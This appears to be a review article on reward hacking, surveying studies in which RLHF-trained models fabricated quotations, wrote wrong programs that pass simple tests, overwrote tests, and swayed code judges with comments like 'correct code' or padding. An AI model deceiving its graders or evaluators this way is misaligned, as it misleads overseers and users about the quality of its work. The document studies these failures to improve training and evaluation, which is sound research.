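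For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. A task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

There was no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so the researchers based the training reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, defined as the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward predicted the evaluators' later verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49 for the true reward. The correlation between different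 people's verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to check the passage answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well to check the programs. They had started with 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model or submitting reports that read like ChatGPT's.

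Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage, which they could see on screen, and ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own inputs. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each task used 250 questions. In 200 of them, the model was either right both before and after training or wrong both times, in balanced numbers. In the other 50, training had changed whether it was right. Wen and colleagues then reweighted the results to represent all questions.

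A correct verdict on a passage question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, pay also depended on how confident the evaluator claimed to be:

| Stated confidence | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator who couldn't tell whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that training the model made people more confident in wrong programs.

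### More approval without more correct answers

The table compares verdicts on outputs from before and after training. The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in the mix of questions can't affect them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
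| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. On the passages with the general reward model, it went from about 52% to about 50%.

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They probably also rejected more correct answers than before. About half the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in false acceptance should have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6. (This is approximate, because the false-acceptance rates leave out the questions on which training changed the result.)

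Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people could not have caused the whole increase. They rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% for programs, though the result for programs came from only ten people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators made at least as much effort after the policy was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes for passages, and they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

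Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward and had people check 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than under the imitation rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward mattered and that reinforcement learning does not always make wrong answers more convincing. However, on the passages, the policy learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it, and its unconvincing arguments often left people unsure.

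### How the outputs changed

Before training, the model already invented evidence about the passages, but often badly. It might quote something irrelevant, or begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more believable and its arguments were more consistent. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The earlier version argued from general principles, while the later one offered quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the later version and gave the statistics as a reason. In other cases, the trained model selected real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even someone who looked them up could be misled.

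Training also changed the incorrect programs. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, many passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, none of which had appeared in training. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and were less likely to contain the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained policy's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators quickly found the error in the first program because it was in a clearly separate function. They couldn't follow the nested loops in the second, so they wrote more tests, and the program passed them all.

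A policy can produce most of this effect by learning to pass easy tests, without learning anything about people. Suppose that 35 of 100 programs are correct, 20 pass simple tests but fail harder ones, and 45 fail even the simple tests. (The 35 is close to the real starting accuracy, and the other numbers are invented.) A person who runs only simple tests accepts 20 of the 65 wrong programs, or 31%. If training gets another 12 of the wrong programs to pass the simple tests, that person accepts 32 of the 65, or 49%, and overall approval rises by 12 points. These changes are close to the measured ones, although no more programs are correct than before. The loss of readability is harder to explain this way, since the reward didn't depend on how a program was written.

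### A detector that failed

Wen and colleagues then tested whether a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, could identify the wrong outputs. Earlier researchers at Anthropic had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They took two short texts in which an assistant is asked if it is helpful, one where it answers yes and one where it answers no. The difference between the activations for the two texts gave them a direction, and they scored each new output by its position along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this method with a small neural network and searched over many settings. Probing reached an AUC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent, but even the best setting did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

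The probe's failure doesn't show that the policy was hiding what it knew. A sleeper agent's flawed programs all follow a trigger, which may leave a common trace in its activations. But when a policy that has learned to pass two easy tests writes a wrong program, it may contain no internal sign of the error for a probe to detect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) preregistered Wen and colleagues' result as its interpretation of a possible null result in one of its own experiments. One kind of probe and one small policy are limited evidence for that interpretation, and other detectors may do better.

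### What the policy and its grader could read

Other researchers took the study as evidence about ordinary training. The theoretical paper *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of how a misspecified reward can shift a policy's behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found problems when they examined its code.

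In the passage task, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, they could judge whether the argument sounded right but could not check it. The policy received only the start of the passage, because the code set a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to settle the questions. It judged the openings insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

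Training under these conditions gave the policy little opportunity to become more accurate and no reliable reward for accuracy, which left only the argument to improve. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, policies learned to give a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

Using the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

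Another run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as it had originally, which suggests that the decline also depended on the older model or its prompts. Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when the true reward falls, so they conclude that it had already disappeared in this run. But if the grader's score rose while accuracy stayed flat, the model was still reward hacking.

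The original team replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long article either, and that the people whose judgements were used to train the task-specific reward model didn't have the whole passage. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts short, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they hadn't deliberately encouraged deception in their prompts, examples or rewards.

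This defence is only partly convincing. The evaluators had the passage for three minutes, and the people in the earlier study had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward models had neither the passage nor such help. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could easily have missed that the reward models did not receive the passage.

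The passage experiment therefore tested a grader that could not see the evidence, which is a different problem from a grader that is short of time. Even so, Wen and colleagues' human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained policy, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Training against a grader that never saw the text can evidently make a policy more convincing to hurried readers. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the grader skimmed the passage, and the rerun suggests that access to the text can make honest answers the easier way to earn reward.

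The programming result is more reliable. Its reward was incomplete in a more realistic way, because it checked real behaviour on simple inputs, much as the evaluators did. The experiment's code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code and so explain some of the lost readability, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming policy or rerun the task-specific reward model. Each of their runs needed eight large GPUs for about three days.

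### Other studies with human evaluators

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a stronger model, which would mean training a policy on imitated verdicts about correctness and then timing people as they check its work. Several studies cover parts of it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In one role, the policy earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced a smaller grader model, which the researchers retrained between rounds to resist such solutions. As training continued, people with limited time also became worse at judging the wrong solutions. Because the researchers rewarded the policy for deceiving the grader, this isn't evidence that ordinary training has the same result, but it does show that errors selected to fool a small model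 can also fool people. They also found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder for people to check, much like the unconvincing explanations in Wen and colleagues' passage task.

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises a customer who must choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot has the information it needs to be honest, because it can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't see the table. A larger language model played the customer and gave feedback right after the conversation, before learning whether the purchase met its needs. In simulations, training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on this feedback raised the customer's satisfaction but pushed the customer's true utility below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, when none of the three did.

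Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of 8-billion-parameter chatbots. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after | True utility | Regret rate |
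|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a trainer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. These results address one objection to the passage experiment, because the policy could have told the truth and still learned to mislead. However, the grader again could not see the relevant facts, and it was a simulated person. The human study was also narrow. It used ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies and did not include the chatbot as it was before training.

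The closest evidence for a much larger policy comes from Meta's live chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a policy with 70 billion parameters. With the heart reward at its highest weight, users gave 28% more hearts, but scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models fell. The policy also learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment can't show whether users accepted more errors, because a heart doesn't indicate that the user judged the message correct.

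*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in three experiments in which language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With two Llama models, of 8 and 405 billion parameters, this raised the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The reward model was used only to select replies, not to update the language models, so these results may understate what reinforcement learning would do.

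The chosen replies also contained about 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but it became no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy was more likely a side effect of selecting replies with more apparent facts than anyone would check.

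## Code and long reports graded by models and tests

A language model can read a whole program or report in seconds, so it doesn't run out of time as the human evaluators did. But unless it can run the code, it has to grade the text alone, including comments, variable names, structure and any claim that the code is correct. A test suite runs the program, so comments and variable names don't affect the result, but it covers only the inputs that somebody chose.

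### Comments and names that sway a judge

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a program's text alone can change a judge's verdict. They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each. They removed the comments and then made edits that left each program's behaviour unchanged. The judges saw the problem and the program, but no tests or reference solution.

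The table shows how often four judges accepted the Python programs. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs accepted.

| Judge | Unedited | Comment reading "correct code" | Variables renamed to 24 random letters | Comments describing the wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 87.3 / 44.6 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
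| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 18.1 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

Adding a two-word comment raised the judges' acceptance of wrong programs by 12 to 25 points. It also raised their acceptance of correct programs, so they could still tell the two apart about as well as before. In effect, the comment lowered their threshold for accepting a program. A policy that learned to add the comment would gain only until every program in a group had it, as with polish in the simple model of a grader that sometimes ignores content.

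Padding a program with unused functions can also help a policy get wrong code accepted. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight, which made the programs more than five times as long, raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 53.4% and of correct ones by only 10 points. When Gemini was asked to write test cases before giving a verdict, the "correct code" comment raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

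Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, put misleading cues in the judge's instructions instead of the code. One GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the instructions contained distracting material. A policy doesn't normally write its judge's instructions, so this is more a risk for the trainer who writes them than something the policy could learn to exploit. Judges that fail to give a usable verdict are also mainly a problem for the trainer. A general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on about 44% of inputs, compared with about 99% for a version specialised in code.

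Both studies used fixed programs, but there is some evidence that policies change the text around their code during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained policies on coding tasks that they could cheat on, for example by overwriting the tests, and in some runs used a judge to catch the cheating. Of the cheating programs, 29% from runs with a judge had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% from runs without one. The judge was more likely to miss cheating when such explanations were present.

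### Tests that pass wrong programs

A test suite that passes a wrong program once will pass it every time the policy writes it. A planted flaw of this kind, the "python" trigger, ruined the policy in the arithmetic experiment. Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) tested whether the flaws in an ordinary test suite do similar damage, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

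The exercises came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. Programs earned reward for passing the original tests in five runs and the extra tests in five otherwise identical runs. Zhang then scored all the policies on 292 new problems with the larger MBPP+ suites.

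The policies trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the other set. On the new problems they scored 0.20 points lower (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. That limit was generous, because training improved both sets of policies by only about 2 points. A loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of that gain.

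Before training, Zhang also tried to predict on which problems the original tests would reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, counted the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share among rewarded programs during training. On the 77 problems that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, against 2.1% on the other 173. For two other small models, the correlation was 0.81 (DeepSeek family) and 0.70 (Llama family).

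The audit worked so well because training changed the models' errors very little. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained models were already producing most of the same wrong outputs. GRPO helps explain this because it gives a correct and a wrong program the same advantage when both pass in the same group, so the update does not favour the wrong one. It favours wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups where anything passed. There was also no simple trick to repeat. On the problem that produced the most of these errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

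Zhang then ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama runs could have missed a modest rise. By contrast, the programming policy that Wen and colleagues trained learned to get more wrong programs past simple tests. Their problems were much harder and their reward used only the two easiest tests, so passing tests without solving the problem could increase the policy's reward more. Nobody has varied difficulty and test coverage together to find the point at which the result changes.

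The extra tests had flaws too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs for which the Qwen policies had been rewarded but which the larger suite rejected. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The larger suite had rejected others for reasons such as invalid inputs, time limits or a mistake in the tests. Zhang's first set of rules had put the figure at 68.8%, which is a reason to read a sample of the disagreements between two suites before counting them as bugs.

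A judge could catch many of the errors that the original tests missed. Without running the programs, GPT-5.6 distinguished wrong programs by the DeepSeek and Llama policies from correct ones with an AUC of 0.96, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so with an AUC of about 0.89. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own programs, their AUCs were only 0.62 and 0.64. Swapping the judges made little difference, which suggests that these programs were harder to judge regardless of whether the judge had written them. A capable policy's errors may therefore be harder to see, though this evidence comes from two models on one benchmark. Most of the wrong programs also had no correct program for the same problem to compare with, so the judges may partly have been recognising which problems had weak tests.

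### Exploits that models were slow to learn

Zhang's policies could exploit only accidental flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce deliberate exploitation, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of planted exploit. These ranged from trivial ones, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, to hard ones, such as changing the test inputs so that the expected answers, computed from the same inputs, would match the program's output. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit, and a secure checker showed whether a program had really solved the problem.

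The group expected reinforcement learning to produce hacking, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group tried many variants of the training, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and the secure checker's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the programs behind that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that thin tests missed, like those in Zhang's experiment.

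EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%. A flawed checker that caused no trouble with one model may therefore fail with another from a different family, so a trainer who changes the starting model should repeat the pilot run.

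### How well judges rate long documents

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests LLM judges on documents averaging 9,250 tokens. Most earlier tests used texts of a few hundred tokens. The benchmark combines six datasets with expert labels: two of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning, and clinical reviews. For the chains of reasoning, the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. For the rest, accuracy is the share of document pairs on which the judge's preference matches the experts'.

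The table gives each judge's accuracy without help and with a reference, such as the correct answer or an expert's report. The average leaves out creative writing, which has no references. Qwen3-32B had its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off.

| Judge | Average | Final answers | Research reports in Word format | Clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
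| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.83 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Qwen3-Max's 0.67 was the highest average of any judge in any setting. A tie counts as a mistake unless the experts also had a tie, so a judge can score below 0.5 without doing worse than guessing. A judge that gives most reports the same score does badly on this measure, as it would in GRPO.

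Judges had to choose which of two clinical reviews had better insights. Without help, the eight judge configurations scored between 0.41 and 0.57. With only 180 comparisons, even the highest score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Some verdicts depended on the order of the documents. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of each pair, GPT-5.2 chose the document in the same position both times in 55.6% of cases.

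A reference helped most with final answers because comparing two answers is easier for the judge than solving the problem. An expert's report is a much weaker guide, since two good reports on the same question can differ in almost every sentence. The effect of rubrics also varied by task. Averaged over the judges, a rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71, but lowered it on the clinical reviews and on the content of the surveys.

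Length alone does not explain the errors. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into quarters by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges across them. Accuracy generally fell with length for the Word reports, the surveys and the chains of reasoning. It peaked in the second quarter for the other research reports, did not decline for creative writing, and showed no clear pattern for the clinical reviews. Even where accuracy fell, the longer documents may have answered harder questions.

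In one of the failures, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered general topics such as software syntax, and only a few sentences addressed orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A policy trained on this judge could earn a high reward by writing at length about the subject without answering the question.

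Even a judge that agreed perfectly with these experts could miss false claims, because the experts rated the quality of each research report without checking every claim. To check claims, a judge needs the sources. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looking for false sentences flagged 80% of the correct ones when it was not given the source article, and 31% when it was. With the source, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false sentences, rose from 0.565 to 0.769. On summaries of long documents, however, the judge made little use of the source, which raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

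How the trainer asks for a judgment also matters. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that, without an ideal rubric, judges evaluated research reports better by comparing them than by scoring each one alone.

### Training on long answers

These results suggest that a policy trained to write reports for a judge would learn to make them longer and better organised but not more accurate. No published training run appears to have shown this for full-length reports. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long answers to medical and scientific questions.

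Each question had its own rubric, and a model decided which criteria an answer met. The researchers compared two models as graders. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. During training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

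The wrongly credited answers often met only part of a criterion. For example, a grader might accept a recommendation when the criterion also required the reason for it. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did, so exploitation in this range depended far more on the grader's skill than on the policy's size.

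The better grader did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but without them it preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
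| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or other things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer about a disease, but they can't list every false statement an answer could make about it.

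The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The panel's scale counted errors, giving the lowest rating to answers with five or more false claims, so a longer answer could score worse even if the same proportion of its claims were true. Mahmoud and colleagues found that as answers met more of the criteria for what to include, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A patient reading such an answer would still see more errors. The panel was also instructed to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, which may have strengthened its preference for the untrained policy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in another set of medical runs, averaged over three seeds. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly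 all of them.

Training on actual reports has produced more encouraging results. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long answers with citations. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers against rubrics. Another model added criteria throughout training, including penalties for bad habits it detected, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look very precise. Reinforcement learning raised the trained model's scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points.

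Those benchmarks also use rubrics, so they may reward the same things as the training did. One of them, HealthBench, also rose from 0.214 to 0.316 in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, even though the panel preferred that run's untrained policy when it judged without the rubrics. Shao and colleagues may well have produced better reports. To find out, someone would have to compare, without a rubric, reports from before and after training and check a sample of their claims.

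Policies add or leave out text depending on what the reward counts. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model for creative writing favoured long pieces with explanations of their own merits. The policy trained on it wrote explanations averaging 417 units of length, compared with 58 for a policy trained with a different kind of reward model. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward that only penalised unsupported sentences made one model's answers much shorter within a few steps.

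A policy can become more accurate but less useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were true. That share rose by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Some of the true claims had little to do with the question. When the reward also covered relevance, the share of true claims still rose by 23.1 points, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated another method and similarly found that the reward rose as the policy added claims that were supported but irrelevant.

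### The price of a second check

A program's grade is easy to check independently. Zhang could run about a hundred extra tests on every program, and the results didn't depend on how the program looked to a reader. The extra tests had their own mistakes, but a person could settle any single disagreement by running the program and looking at the output.

A long report has no equivalent. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260, or roughly $3.50 per report, for ratings of 640 research reports by experts who did not check every claim. Shao and colleagues trained on about 9,000 questions. If a policy wrote eight reports for each question, rating all of them at that price would cost about $250,000. Rating a sample of 200 would cost about $700, which is affordable at several points in a training run, but the sample could miss rare errors.

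Automatic checks on parts of a report take less effort. A program can confirm that a cited page exists and contains the quoted words, but a policy can pass that check by copying. A trainer can also mix in some questions whose central answer is already known and give the judge that answer. References helped the judge most in this setting, but the known answer doesn't show whether the report's other claims are correct.

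## Specialised language and expert subjects

A short text can be as hard to check as a long report if the grader doesn't know the subject. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor has just prescribed fluconazole, which treats fungal infections. Two answers explain what to do:

- Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin. Warfarin therefore builds up in the blood, and its dose may need to come down.
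- Warfarin inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down fluconazole. Fluconazole therefore builds up in the blood, and its dose may need to come down.

The first answer is right, but the second swaps the two drugs. A patient who followed the second would stay on the full dose of warfarin and might bleed. A layperson can tell that both answers are about drugs and name an enzyme, and that each conclusion follows from its premise. But they can't tell from the wording which drug blocks the enzyme, so they could only guess which answer is right.

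If a grader gives both answers the same score, training doesn't favour the wrong one. But suppose a third answer says in plain words that the antifungal strengthens the effect of warfarin and that the patient may need less warfarin. This is also correct, but a grader that treats technical terms as a sign of knowledge may score it below the other two. The policy is then rewarded for using more technical terms, whether or not it knows how they are related. The same applies to references and credentials if the grader never looks them up.

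Like other surface features, technical terms are usually a sign of knowledge in human writing, but a language model can produce them without that knowledge. Readers can like a term even when it is empty. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that added a meaningless label for the thing being explained.

### Equations and brain scans

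Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether an irrelevant equation makes research look better. He recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

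| Field of degree | People | Average rating gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Experience of reading research gave no protection, since the equation's effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. The medical group is too small to show whether doctors are immune (the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 12).

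Eriksson points out that he didn't test mathematical skill directly, so something else about the fields may explain the difference. He also didn't test an irrelevant sentence in ordinary words, so some of the gain may have come from the extra length or the mention of a model. No one appears to have replicated the study directly. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a register of replications, records a failed attempt in 2018 to reproduce a related finding that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive.

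The evidence on irrelevant neuroscience is stronger. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad one just restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing further. This addition raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 laypeople and 22 neuroscience students. It did not do so among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was included.

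In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones.

The experts weren't detectably better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings across all participants were 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for bad ones. Expertise seems to have removed the appeal of the irrelevant detail without making people much better at judging the explanations. Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but had fewer, so a larger study might have found a difference.

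The effect also varies with the material. The same team had run a classroom version with 887 students, using only the example about knowing facts, and the good explanation without neuroscience scored highest. A meta-analysis they cite, covering 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to explanations that mentioned neuroscience. The two effects were independent, so length doesn't explain the appeal of neuroscience. Any reference to the brain made an explanation more appealing, even without technical jargon. In another of the paper's experiments, summarised in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except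 when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. This is a concern for anyone who trains a reward model on laypeople's comparisons of expert answers.

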